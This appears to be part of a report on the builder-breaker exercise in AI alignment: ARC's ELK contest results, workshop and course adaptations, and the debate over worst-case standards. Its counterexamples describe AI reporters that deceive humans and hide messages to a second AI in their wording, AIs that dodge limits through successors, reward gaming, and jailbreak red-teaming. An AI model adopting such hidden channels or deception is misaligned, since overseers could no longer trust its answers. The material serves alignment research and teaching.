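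The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the final figures in *ELK prize results*. Of the 197 proposals, 32 won prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, and roughly seven proposals in ten won nothing. ARC was surprised by how many submissions were good, and several contained tricks or counterexamples its researchers had not seen.

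Early proposals seem to have done better. If the total covers both rounds, the first 30 averaged about $2,300 and the other 167 about $1,200. The keenest and best-prepared people may have entered first. ARC also admitted that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves, that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, and that it had no time to correct its mistakes. It warned that failing to win was not a consistent signal about a proposal's value. The awards therefore can't show teachers whether entrants improved over the six weeks.

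### Grading one line of ideas

ARC's grades depended on what the breaker had to assume to defeat a proposal. This is clearest in a series of related ideas that many entrants took up at different points.

When a theft leaves the footage unchanged, the direct translator's answers change and the human simulator's don't, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's breaker replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible given the footage, and then describes that situation. Its answers vary a great deal but have nothing to do with what happened. The breaker needed no new assumption, because the simulator was already allowed to be much simpler and faster than the translator. The best proposals of this kind got honourable mentions.

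The next idea was to reward only useful variation. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, usually guessing the activations inside the predictor (the numbers its network computes as it runs). The better the second AI does, the more reward the reporter gets. An honest description of the vault should help with this, but random noise should not.

The breaker responds that the reporter can hide a code in its phrasing. Suppose the second AI asks 100 yes-or-no questions and the reporter has eight ways of phrasing each answer. Each choice of phrasing carries three bits of information, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the phrasings together carry 300 bits, while the honest yeses and noes carry at most 100. In training, the reporter and the second AI can settle on a convention in which "Yes, it is" stands for one string of digits and "It certainly is" for another. The reporter then says whatever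 a person would believe and uses the wording to pass the predictor's activations to the second AI.

The reporter can pass hidden information even without varying its wording. Suppose there is only one way to say yes, and 40 of the questions are about things people can't determine. No labeller will contradict the reporter on those, so it can use its answers to encode 40 bits of its choice. Honest answers would carry as much information only if they were as unpredictable as coin tosses. If the true answer to each question is "no" 95% of the time, the 40 honest answers carry about 11 bits in total, and the reward favours a dishonest reporter. ARC believed that channels like these are essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals vulnerable to them.

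Better entrants anticipated this. They removed the wording or asked only questions with a few possible answers, and they required the answers to be consistent with each other. If a reporter answers that nobody entered the vault, it can't then answer that the robber left by the roof. It has to hide its message through its choice among many coherent stories, and this could take far more computation than inventing answers one at a time.

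To defeat this version, the breaker needs a world in which the reporter can easily choose which story to tell. ARC's simplest example is a story about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which hardly constrains the reporter's other answers. The builder can rule that out by asking only about the vault. But wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves a lot unsettled, including whether any took place. A reporter could say that the camera has been hacked just because the next digit of its message is a 1. ARC was not sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently. It could imagine worlds where this was possible but regarded them as a substantial extra assumption, and it gave these proposals prizes.

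The scheme rewards a builder for a failed idea in proportion to how much trouble it gave the breaker. That seems right for a class in which every idea is going to fail. Somebody still has to decide when an assumption is new, which ARC itself found difficult. Several entrants wanted to penalise reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations. The breaker replied that predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than working out what is true. This reply has the same structure as the counterexample in the ELK report, where a careful robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal, though the two are not quite the same. ARC called the case a little ambiguous, and was glad that most of these proposals had other ingredients that required a more complicated reply.

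### Two hundred proposals, sixteen ideas

ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexample that defeated them. Sixteen groups cover about 90% of the submissions, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The prizes were even more concentrated. ARC's list of winners by family has 29 entries, each a person or a team, and 16 of them won for proposing to make the reporter useful to a second AI.

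Marks is the only winner listed for a quite different approach, requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, at about two thousandths of a second, the screen goes up between two frames and no viewer can notice it. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". A penalty for large changes in the answers after small changes in the world should therefore count against the simulator.

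The difficulty is in measuring a small change in the world. The natural measure is a small change in the predictor's activations, but the breaker can choose a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence, yet the new sentence can describe a very different vault. The honest reporter is then the one whose answers change abruptly when the activations change slightly. Requiring the predictor to learn a smoother representation doesn't obviously help, because small changes in smooth quantities can have large consequences. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

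The proposals about reading fewer activations are useful in a class because the attempts to repair them lead back to the starting point, where the reporter chooses what to read. Given that choice, it can pick the smallest set of activations that reveals people's beliefs. The builder might therefore fix in advance which activations the reporter may use for each question. But a predictor could store claims about the world in the order it inferred them, so nobody could know beforehand where a given fact will be. Giving the reporter a random selection also fails if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator, because any selection large enough for the translator will almost certainly be large enough for the simulator. The builder then has to let the reporter choose again.

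ARC sorted most of the remaining serious ideas into these families:

| Proposal | The breaker's reply | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a simulator by checking whether another model can reuse it to predict people | The reporter is a simulator scrambled so that nothing else can reuse it | Honourable mention |
| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but can't show what people will believe | The compressor works out which situations people would think possible and stores a short code for one of them | Prize |
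| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, rerun the predictor, and ask people whether the other answers make sense | The reporter checks one spot for interference, reads any change there as an instruction, and describes what people would expect | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of slightly stronger predictors, each a small change from the last | At some point the predictor adds a new way of representing the world, and simulating people is the simpler way to handle it | Prize |
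| Let the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons as people do | The predictor describes an imaginary room with a computer in it that is running the calculation it wants done | Prize |

The fourth row matters outside the contest because ARC connects it with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest. They reason that staying honest would take a smaller update than becoming dishonest. The counterexample gives students a specific explanation of when this might fail.

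ARC described seven more groups of proposals that received no awards, and several go back to better labels or better cameras. Many entrants proposed AI assistants for the labellers, although the ELK report had already explained why that fails. Others wanted to train on a series of increasingly careful human judges and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The breaker says that it may extrapolate only to a somewhat more careful judge, whom a clever enough plan can still fool. Some proposed more sensors. These entrants repeated early moves even though they could consult a written record of the rounds. Reading why an approach fails may not be enough to make someone recognise it under another name.

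The convergence helps an instructor, who can prepare sixteen replies and be ready for most of what a class will say. It is weaker evidence that people naturally have these ideas, because all the entrants started from the same report, with the same worked rounds and list of awkward features, and some read each other's comments. On the forum page for the first-round results, one of the people paid for an earlier idea estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without a comment by Scott Viteri. He asked ARC to pass a quarter of his prize to Viteri, who then won $10,000 with a proposal of his own. Grouping by counterexample also makes proposals look more alike than they are, since the same bad reporter can be a counterexample to two different schemes.

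### What it cost people, and what they say they learned

Several people reported their hours under Karnofsky's post, but nobody recorded entrants' hours systematically. Karnofsky has almost no formal technical education. By 7 January he had spent 10 to 15 hours on the problem and did not think he was clearly on track for a prize. The first round closed a week later, and ARC valued his proposals at $15,000. He put his total at 20 to 30 hours, much of it on walks or otherwise away from a computer. He did not think he had advanced the field, but he had wanted to understand the ELK report well enough to nitpick it, and he thought he did. He also had advantages that most learners lack, because he had talked with Christiano at length about AI safety and commented on a draft of the report.

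Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism with some experience of machine learning and none of safety research, took a week off work for the contest. He found a proposal that got past the report's counterexamples to its own penalties, but a very similar counterexample defeated it. Beforehand, he would have given himself about a one in three chance of getting that far. He thought the first three days were well spent but was less sure about the last one or two. By the end he was more optimistic that people could solve alignment, though he attributed this partly to having recently read some very pessimistic debates.

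Rohin Shah, an experienced alignment researcher, needed about five hours to get to know the report and one more to produce a proposal and its counterexample. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's authors, guessed that, coming to it fresh, she would have needed about 20 hours for an even chance at $5,000. Xu said he would consider a newcomer with a technical degree a fairly good fit for alignment research if they reached a decent proposal after ten hours of reading, ten of sorting out confusions and ten of trying. He added that someone who fails this test may still be a good fit.

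These figures suggest that a beginner needs about 20 to 40 hours to make one good move on ELK, and that more than half of that time goes to understanding the set-up. Several people stopped well short of that. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies within two hours, but found them suspiciously easy and hesitated to send them for fear of wasting ARC's time. Xu replied that ARC would like to see them. A software engineer found the first part of the report easy to follow and much of the rest difficult. Another reader felt for the first time that he might be able to contribute to AI safety, then met so many unfamiliar terms that asking about them all seemed overwhelming. He wanted a Zoom class of a couple of hours where he could ask questions of someone who understood the material.

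The fullest account by a participant is in a later LessWrong review of the ELK report. The reviewer had just moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and the contest was one of their first contacts with the subject. They thought most of the value came from seeing the builder-breaker method in action and from having to work out why their own training strategy might produce a human simulator. Only the second benefit needs a contest, since anyone can see the method in action by reading the report's worked rounds. The review therefore supports careful reading nearly as much as it supports playing.

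The reviewer also describes a small subculture of people who, in January and February 2022, went on weekend retreats about ELK and traded training strategies over meals. Many junior researchers used the problem as their first test of whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer guesses that at least 100 people engaged with it, and quite plausibly more than 500. One of the reviewer's friends came to Berkeley to work on ELK and later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. The reviewer thinks the contest sped this up a good deal, but concedes that people may have thought less independently because so many were focused on the same problem.

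Many of them were also confused about the problem. They asked whether ELK was the whole of alignment, where the predictor was supposed to come from, and whether a reporter that could interpret a superintelligent predictor would have to be superintelligent itself, and therefore dangerous. Christiano answered some of this in later comments. The reviewer felt that the report lacked an introduction and found it strange to judge proposals by their worst case. An instructor can deal with the confusion by spending a few minutes at the start explaining where ELK fits within alignment and what it assumes.

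Another LessWrong reviewer admired the report as an example of how to set a problem but gave up after a few pages because it was an effort to read. A third thought newcomers should begin with Christiano's *My research methodology*, which shows how he arrived at the problem. Many more people must have given up, and hardly any of them left comments. The people who reported their hours had chosen to enter, already cared about AI safety, and mostly had technical training. Nobody gave a similar group a good summary and 20 hours to study it, so we can't tell from the contest whether playing taught them more than reading would have.

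### What became of the winners

Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round for his own work and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. By the summer of 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, he was one of three permanent members of its theory team, alongside Christiano and Xu. If the contest was mostly a search for staff, at least one hire followed it. But Hilton was hardly a beginner trained by the format. MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, his profile at a programme that pairs people entering the field with established researchers, lists a doctorate in set theory and earlier work at the AI company OpenAI. He might also have joined without any contest, since ARC's *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* shows that it was running an ordinary hiring round in early 2022.

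Marks finished his doctorate in 2023. On his Harvard page, *Samuel Marks*, he describes moving from number theory to a postdoctoral post at Northeastern University to study the inner workings of language models, in the hope of helping to align them. His career fits the story that ELK drew mathematicians into the field, though he doesn't mention the contest on that page. A fair count of careers would also need records of the other winners and of the entrants who won nothing, but there is no comparable record for most of those winners and none at all for the other entrants.

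By 2023 ARC had changed how it chose people. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematical and computer science puzzles at home, had a short phone call and spent a day at the office. By then ARC's research had led to concrete mathematical problems, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the contest had picked people badly. ARC still trains newcomers in the breaker's role. Hilton now mentors people for ARC through MATS, and the projects listed in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* include coming up with counterexamples to algorithms that others have proposed.

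## How workshops and courses have adapted the exercise

Workshops usually last an afternoon, which is far less time than beginners needed to make one good move on ELK. Perhaps for this reason, most people who have taught with the format have dropped ELK and instead ask players to work on the whole problem of preventing an AI disaster, which takes a sentence to explain.

### A plan for avoiding disaster

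In June 2023 a forum writer published instructions for an exercise on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The writer had run an earlier version as a workshop and took the names "builder" and "breaker" from the ELK report. They knew of no other way to train people's intuitions about which approaches to AGI safety are promising. They were confident that the idea was useful but less sure of the details. They didn't publish the workshop's attendance or length, or what participants produced.

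In the builder phase, each player writes a plausible story of how people might avoid extinction or loss of control caused by AGI. The story can be rough, and it can rely on laws or treaties as well as technology. In the breaker phase, the player adds detail to the plan until they understand how it fails, then repairs it and repeats the process. Players should rely only on their own understanding and set aside thoughts like "cleverer people than me believe this would work" during the exercise.

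Many players can't think of a plan. The organiser tells them to write down roughly what they expect to happen if somebody builds AGI. If that story ends badly, they can start as the breaker with that failure and then look for a fix. They can also ask someone who is optimistic about AGI, or borrow a published proposal. Players who can't find a flaw should go through different kinds of failure, and then show the plan to other people. If a plan still seems beyond repair after they have consulted people who like similar ideas, they have finished the exercise and can start again with a new plan.

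One reader suggested that breakers who get stuck should imagine how a real person would get around the safeguards, because talk about superintelligence easily becomes vague or magical. If no ordinary person could do it, the breaker should imagine someone who can make ten copies of herself, think ten times as fast and write code with superhuman accuracy.

The published example starts with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The builder argues that an oracle would be very useful, and safe because it doesn't act in the world and has no reason to work against us. The breaker asks what its owners would do with it, since a rival company could build an AI that does act in the world six months later, and that AI could still cause a catastrophe. The builder then proposes training the oracle to predict whether a research programme would end in disaster, and what would happen if someone tried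 to persuade a particular person to stop it. The oracle would warn its owners when a rival was close to building something dangerous and advise them on how to persuade the rival to stop.

This objection wouldn't be allowed in ARC's game, where the breaker has to describe a bad reporter that the training could produce. Here the oracle works as intended and the disaster comes from elsewhere. Students who have only played ELK never have to think about the rival company, so the wider game teaches them something new. But nobody in the example questions the claim that an oracle has no reason to work against us, even though the whole case for its safety depends on it. The repair makes that claim harder to believe, since an AI that works out how to change people's minds has considerable influence over the world. The organiser was also somewhat dissatisfied with the example, because its flaw is so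 obvious that players can find it without going into much detail.

### The game tree

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a mentor at MATS, ran a group version in the summer of 2022. As he describes in *MATS Models*, he asked participants to list strategies for alignment, how each one fails, how to patch the failures, how the patches fail, and so on. When a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, participants look for evidence for and against it. The result is a game tree, a branching record of proposals, objections and repairs. Once the tree becomes unmanageable, participants look for difficulties that appear on many branches and consolidate them.

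About 15 people wrote the first tree together, as one enormous nested list in a Google document. Wentworth found the chaos delightful, but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it. He thought a dedicated red team, whose members only attack proposals, might help, and that sticky notes on a wall might work better than a document.

John Wentworth changed the exercise for the next group, in late 2022. A participant's day-by-day record, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, describes the training, which ran online four days a week for six weeks, with most workshops lasting about an hour. On the second day, participants split into groups of two or three. One person listed as many proposals as possible in a shared document, the others wrote objections underneath, and the first person added repairs below those. Wentworth told them to aim for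 breadth over depth. The smaller groups fit his general view that no more than three people can actively work on the same thing at once.

The participant found that players could do this quickly only if they already knew a range of proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested that others look up descriptions online while playing. In the fifth week, the groups made a second tree after reading published arguments against the strategies they found most promising. They then asked which failures kept coming up. Wentworth calls these failures taut constraints and thinks researchers have to address them directly.

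In the next day's workshop, each participant picked a strategy and looked for its closest real-world analogy, as a check on their ideas from outside the tree. For example, some researchers hope that two AI systems arguing in front of a human judge will bring out the truth. The nearest analogy is a jury trial. Juries are far from perfect at reaching true conclusions, which Wentworth thinks is a pretty bad sign for the strategy. The participant mostly agreed, but found that some strategies had no good analogy.

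Wentworth uses the tree because he thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends or on problems that matter little. He hopes it will lead them sooner to the problems that keep recurring. His main example is ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. He, Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, all came to work on it by different routes. According to Wentworth, Christiano got there within months of adopting the builder-breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. But Christiano was already an experienced researcher, so his history is weak evidence about beginners. Since Wentworth works on the problem himself, a teacher who treats reaching it as the sign of a good session may just be measuring agreement with him. Wentworth says he doesn't know whether his workshops teach lasting skills, though people tell him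 they get a lot out of doing each one once. In a reply to the participant's record, he wrote that many of the exercises probably needed more time than he had given them.

The exercise also spread beyond MATS. One person who came across it at an EAGx conference (a regional effective altruism event) was amazed never to have done anything like it, and helped to publicise a two-hour session at a local meetup. Players there would define the alignment problem, then propose solutions, find problems with them and suggest patches. The announcement warned that the exercise might not work so well for people without a basic understanding of AI safety. Nobody seems to have published an account of how either session went.

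### What one group wrote down

One group's tree is available as a shared document called *Alignment Game Tree*. It has no names or date, so it is unclear whether it comes from Wentworth's training. The players considered seven proposals. In the most developed branch, the builder suggests an AI that does a task under strict limits, with only five minutes and few resources. The breaker replies that the AI could hand the task to an AI with no limits, or to another five-minute AI that does the same, and so on endlessly. The builder then suggests banning the AI from creating successors, which would require an exact definition of a successor. Other suggested repairs are to confine the AI to a fixed amount of computing power or to make it truly value finishing within five minutes. The breaker answers that defining what it means to care about finishing in five minutes may be as hard as aligning the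 AI.

In another branch, the builder proposes that a group of people supervise an AI slightly cleverer than any one of them, and that AI systems then supervise slightly cleverer ones, step by step. The breaker objects that an AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment. The builder accepts that this would defeat the proposal but argues that it works if progress is gradual. The breaker then describes an AI whose values drift so slightly at each step that nobody notices. The players have now found an assumption the proposal needs, that progress is gradual, and a way it could fail even if that assumption holds.

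Most of the other objections are weaker. In four of the eight moves they labelled "breaker", the players ask "How do we know?" For example, when the builder suggests that an AI might develop habits that embody human values, the breaker asks how we would know that it had, which gives the builder little to work with. Under ARC's rules, the breaker would have to describe an AI that passes the builder's tests without having those habits, and the builder could then try to design a test that catches it. Two of the seven proposals have almost nothing written under them, probably because the players covered so many at once.

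A player can also write a tree alone. In *Technical alignment game tree draft*, a forum user sorts strategies by how developers build the AI, mainly to organise their own thoughts. For AI trained entirely by reward, the user notes that optimising any plausible objective too hard leads the AI to game it. One repair is to make the objective harder to game as the AI becomes more capable. The user then objects that people can only catch the gaming if they can see how the AI works, which also gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Sorting strategies this way makes it clear which kind of AI each objection is about, which the group's document often leaves out, but there is no opponent to test the objections.

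### Asking which words need definitions

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an earlier piece by Abram Demski, describes almost the same exercise as the 2023 instructions, whose author discovered it after writing them. In Demski's version, players work on the whole problem until they have a vague but plausible plan in plain English, then ask which terms they would have to define more rigorously to fill in or judge the plan. They try to write technical definitions and check whether these depend on other unclear terms. Demski finds that words such as "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up. He offers this as an exercise for readers and doesn't report running it with a group.

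The group's document shows why this step might be useful. The five-minute branch stops when the players realise they can't say what a successor is or what it means for an AI to care about a deadline. In Wentworth's exercise, players would compare this obstacle with those on other branches, whereas Demski's players would try to write the definitions.

Demski thinks of the game as cooperative, since both players want to find out which plans could work. The builder mainly guards against rejecting good plans, and the breaker against accepting bad ones. An objection is more useful if it rules out many similar plans. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical fault, Demski takes this as a good sign for the builder, because the plan has survived the informal stage and needs a more formal statement. He also lets the builder argue only that a plan will probably work, as long as they state the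 assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely.

He says teachers should expect a misunderstanding about wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. Researchers discuss it so often that a reader could easily conclude they are sure AI systems will do it. The breaker claims only that training by reward can't rule it out. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

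### Soares's game about training and deployment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a narrower game about where an AI's behaviour after release departs from what its developers trained it to do. The idea came out of a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky that began in late 2022, when Soares commented on drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk. Karnofsky summarised their disagreement in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

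Suppose developers train an AI to do scientific research and to avoid obviously dangerous actions. Soares describes a way it could do something dangerous after release. His opponent replies that an AI stupid enough to do that would have done something similar during training, and the training would have corrected it. Soares can then either describe a more sophisticated failure or name something else the AI might have learned, perhaps a cruder rule, that would still lead to the original failure. The players go back and forth until one of them has to assume something far-fetched.

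Soares wins if his opponent can only reply by assuming exotic and unlikely training data. The opponent wins if Soares has to claim that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the failure comes so late that people could already have used the AI for what Soares calls a pivotal act, one that makes the world much safer from later AI systems. Either player can lose by relying on an improbable story, whereas the breaker in ARC's game cannot.

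Soares seems to have played mostly against himself. In a comment on the *Discussion*, he attributes his confidence about the difficulty to exercises that "amount to self-play in the game". This is some evidence that the game can make an expert more certain, but he chose both sides' moves, and a real opponent might have found better replies. One reader wanted a group to meet, play for a while and write up the results. Another suggested playing the game briefly within a larger builder-breaker session. Neither idea seems to have led to a published session.

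### Universities and open courses

The two 2025 university courses with public syllabuses described below don't assign the exercise, although a course has more time than a workshop. In *Call for suggestions*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who splits his time between Harvard and OpenAI, asked for ideas for a new graduate course on AI safety. One commenter proposed builder-breaker arguments in the style of the ELK report as a student project, and also suggested writing a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Barak told a different commenter, who wanted more theory, that he planned to keep the course "very empirical".

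*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), the web page for an autumn course, lists readings and student experiments. The closest thing to a breaker is the red team in an experiment on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The red team assembles a set of attacks, and a blue team studies how models respond to them with different amounts of reasoning. Students can see whether an attack works by running it, so nobody has to judge an argument.

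In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg explains how the staff chose assignments. The course had about 70 students, chosen from 274 who filled in an interest form. Applicants reproduced a published result to get in, and students reproduced another, with a small twist, for their midterm project. For the final project they could do this again or try something more open-ended. Rinberg wanted work that was hard to do and easy to verify, and reproducing a paper's main figure fits both criteria fairly well. A builder-breaker round is much harder to mark, as ARC found in its own contest.

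Students wanted more chances to challenge assumptions and contested claims in AI safety research, which is roughly the breaker's job. The evidence for this is weak, because 21 of 69 students filled in the form and Rinberg had ChatGPT summarise their answers. His recommendations for future years are mostly to start the final projects sooner, share the grading rubrics early and give the student presentations more structure. They don't mention debates or anything like the game.

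Barak did run one open-ended group exercise, in which students wrote their own model specs, documents describing how an AI model should behave. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (2025) calls the discussion fascinating, but it took so much longer than planned that he moved that week's student experiment to the next lecture and skipped some material. He also fears that students learn less when a class becomes too philosophical. A builder-breaker session would probably run over time too, because players can nearly always add another round.

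The published grading scheme of UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) covers homework, a project, a quiz, a reading log and attendance. A commenter on Barak's request praised the "paper debate" in a Princeton graduate course for getting students to engage more deeply. Judging by the name, students debate published papers rather than defend their own proposals.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, has come closer to the builder-breaker exercise. Its *Template Session Plan* (2024), written for its alignment course that March, includes an activity on AI systems that debate each other. Each participant spends four minutes thinking of ways to improve such debates. Pairs then discuss the ideas for eight minutes, including which situations might make them fail, and the whole group talks for another eight. This leaves time for perhaps one round of proposing and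 criticizing ideas, and none for repairing them.

An activity from the previous week reverses the order. Participants start with ten known failures of chatbots trained on people's ratings, such as repeating a user's opinions back to them. They work in pairs to explain the causes, change partners to look for remedies, and spend seven minutes trying to make a real chatbot fail in the same ways. BlueDot Impact's staff had reproduced eight of the ten failures with the version of ChatGPT they used. Participants learn immediately whether they have found a failure, which an ELK player can't do. BlueDot replaced these plans in June 2024.

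BlueDot also removed the part of its alignment course on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. A forum user later considered starting a course on conceptual alignment, with one weekly session for discussing readings and another for trying out ideas on each other. One of BlueDot's founders replied that open discussion is sometimes less valuable and recommended a few specific questions. Builder-breaker rounds would give such a session some structure, but nobody in the exchange proposed them.

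People who apply to a MATS mentor sometimes have to do exercises, though not necessarily this one. Applicants to work with Soares and his colleague Vivek Hebbar answered a set of written research problems, which involve no opponent. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* praises the problems for making people come up with their own ideas and put their confusions into words.

All the dated sessions above took place by the middle of 2023, but people in the field still refer to the game. MATS linked to Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* in job advertisements in 2023 and 2024, and a writer giving advice to alignment researchers linked to it in November 2025.

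### How the versions compare

| Version | Problem | Who plays the breaker | What defeats a proposal | Length | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's ELK report | Getting an AI to report what it knows | The report's authors, who also play the builder | Any conceivable counterexample | Nine rounds, no time limit | Full written dialogue |
| 2023 AGI exercise | Avoiding disaster from AGI, by any means | The player, then other people | A flaw the player finds critical | Not fixed | Written plan |
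| Game tree, summer 2022 | All of alignment | Anyone in a group of about 15 | No fixed rule; players weigh evidence for assumptions | Not stated | One nested list |
| Game tree, late 2022 | All of alignment | The other one or two people in the group | No fixed rule | About an hour | Shared document for each group |
| Demski's exercise (proposed) | Avoiding disaster, then defining key terms | A cooperative partner, or oneself | A counterexample likely enough to undermine the builder's claim | Not fixed | Plan and list of terms |
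| Soares's game (mostly played alone) | Where behaviour after release departs from training | The player who expects failure | A failure that the opponent can only explain away with exotic training data | Not fixed | None required |
| BlueDot Impact's debate activity | Improving debate between AI systems | One's partner | No rule | 20 minutes | Short notes |

All of these versions separate proposing from attacking, which prevents a group from dropping an idea before anyone has stated it properly. Most also keep the repair step, and players usually write something down. Few keep ARC's demand for detail. Soares's game still centres on what training would produce, but in the others the builder can propose almost anything, including a treaty. Hardly anyone running those versions asks the breaker to describe a specific system that training could produce, which leads to vague questions like those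 in the group's document.

Most of the later versions also have no equivalent of ARC's list of awkward features, so a player can imagine a weak AI when defending one plan and a superintelligence when attacking another. Choosing the kind of AI in advance, as the person who wrote a tree alone did, prevents some of this inconsistency.

The wider versions take less time to explain but require players to know more about the field. Newcomers to the game tree understand the task within a minute but may have no proposals to write down, whereas newcomers to ELK can spend ten hours on the rules and then make a reasonable move without knowing much else.

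## Setting the standard: should one conceivable failure defeat a proposal?

ARC's breaker needs only one conceivable counterexample, while most of the workshops that borrowed the game let players argue about what is likely. An instructor has to pick one of these rules, or something in between, before the first round. The choice also affects what students believe afterwards. If players can defeat every proposal with a strange scenario, students may conclude that an AI disaster is certain, or that alignment research consists of inventing such scenarios.

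### Why ARC judges by the worst case

Most techniques for preventing AI systems from deceiving people depend on uncertain facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. In *My research methodology*, Christiano argues that developers should be able to avoid egregious misalignment however those facts turn out. In a comment on the post, he compares this to unpacking a zip file safely. If unpacking a malicious file made a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, most people would think whoever wrote the unzipping software had made an avoidable mistake, whatever the facts about compression. He accepts that such failures are the default without precautions.

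This standard sets a much higher bar for proposals, but Christiano thinks it may make the work easier in some ways. Researchers can think up failures quickly, and because an algorithm meant to work everywhere must also work in simple, extreme cases, they can spend their time on those. An algorithm that survives also has a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can describe yet. If none survives, researchers should at least have found some simple situations in which misalignment looks inevitable. Christiano finds that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one, and he hopes this one will too.

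Karnofsky likes the standard because it lets ARC's researchers consider and reject many ideas quickly. They expect to produce concrete proposals and counterexamples every day. This reason applies more directly to teaching. Students can agree within minutes that a failure is possible, but they could argue all afternoon about whether its probability is 5% or 30%.

In his blog post, Christiano asks the breaker for a "plausible" story, which sounds milder than ARC's later rule. Rohin Shah asked him how he decides a failure story is compelling enough to send him back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't, and called this a pretty low bar.

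### Ranking proposals by how much they help

In a comment on the announcement by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the participant who reviewed the ELK report was unconvinced by its reasons for the worst-case rule. They thought it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they are to reduce the chance of misalignment, since researchers want to lower the risk as much as possible even if no proposal is certain to work. They asked whether ARC ever thought this way, for instance by estimating that a proposal raised the chance of getting the direct translator by about 2%. They also wanted to see ELK in "medium-difficulty scenarios", and to know what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

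Some of this criticism misses how ARC uses the rule. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters, and he wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. The ELK report's section on what ARC would do in practice combines several of the penalties that the report's breaker had defeated. ARC uses the worst-case rule to decide what to think about next, and a developer who had to release a system tomorrow would need some other rule.

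The reviewer is right that a student can't learn this from playing the rounds, because after nine defeats in a row, the nine proposals look equally useless. A ranking would correct that impression, but it's hard to see what evidence would support a figure like 2%.

### Demski's exchange with Alex Turner

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, raised a more damaging objection in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thinks each counterexample encourages players to assume that a speculative danger is real and to consider only proposals that avoid it. He argues that after enough rounds they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions and may have lost touch with the actual problem.

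For example, suppose developers train a network to predict and imitate data, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. The breaker replies that the network may learn to model the training process and pursue reward for its own sake. Turner conjectures that it won't. When the rewards begin, the network already has a concept of a diamond but probably no detailed model of its own training, so the first updates will strengthen the parts that use the diamond concept. Later updates will then do little to strengthen any part that pursues reward. Turner admits that this argument may fail, but he objects that players tend to conclude that basic reward training won't work instead of asking under what conditions a network would model its training. He thinks researchers could study this now by finding out which concepts an imitation-trained network uses to make decisions,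 then watching which of them the rewards strengthen.

Demski replied that Turner seemed to have missed the builder's half of the game, since the builder can answer a counterexample with this sort of argument. He sees the game as a search in which players guess how promising each group of proposals is and go back to one they had rejected if the others turn out worse. He wondered whether Turner had noticed a bias among players toward treating counterexamples as knockdown arguments and forgetting to return to proposals they had dismissed.

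In Demski's coin example, the builder claims that at least one coin will come up heads, and the breaker says they could all come up tails. This defeats the claim under ARC's rule, but Demski would have the players work out the odds. With ten coins, the chance of all tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, it's too small to worry about. Demski also warns builders that a counterexample that is improbable by itself may show that the breaker could easily think of many more like it, and together they may be too probable to dismiss.

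If a counterexample depends on a testable assumption, the builder's next move may be to test it. Turner said this was most of his point. He wrote a short imaginary round in which the builder argues that the risk of reward-seeking is low and the breaker asks what kind of training the builder has in mind, and he agreed that such a game would be productive. He also conceded that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version.

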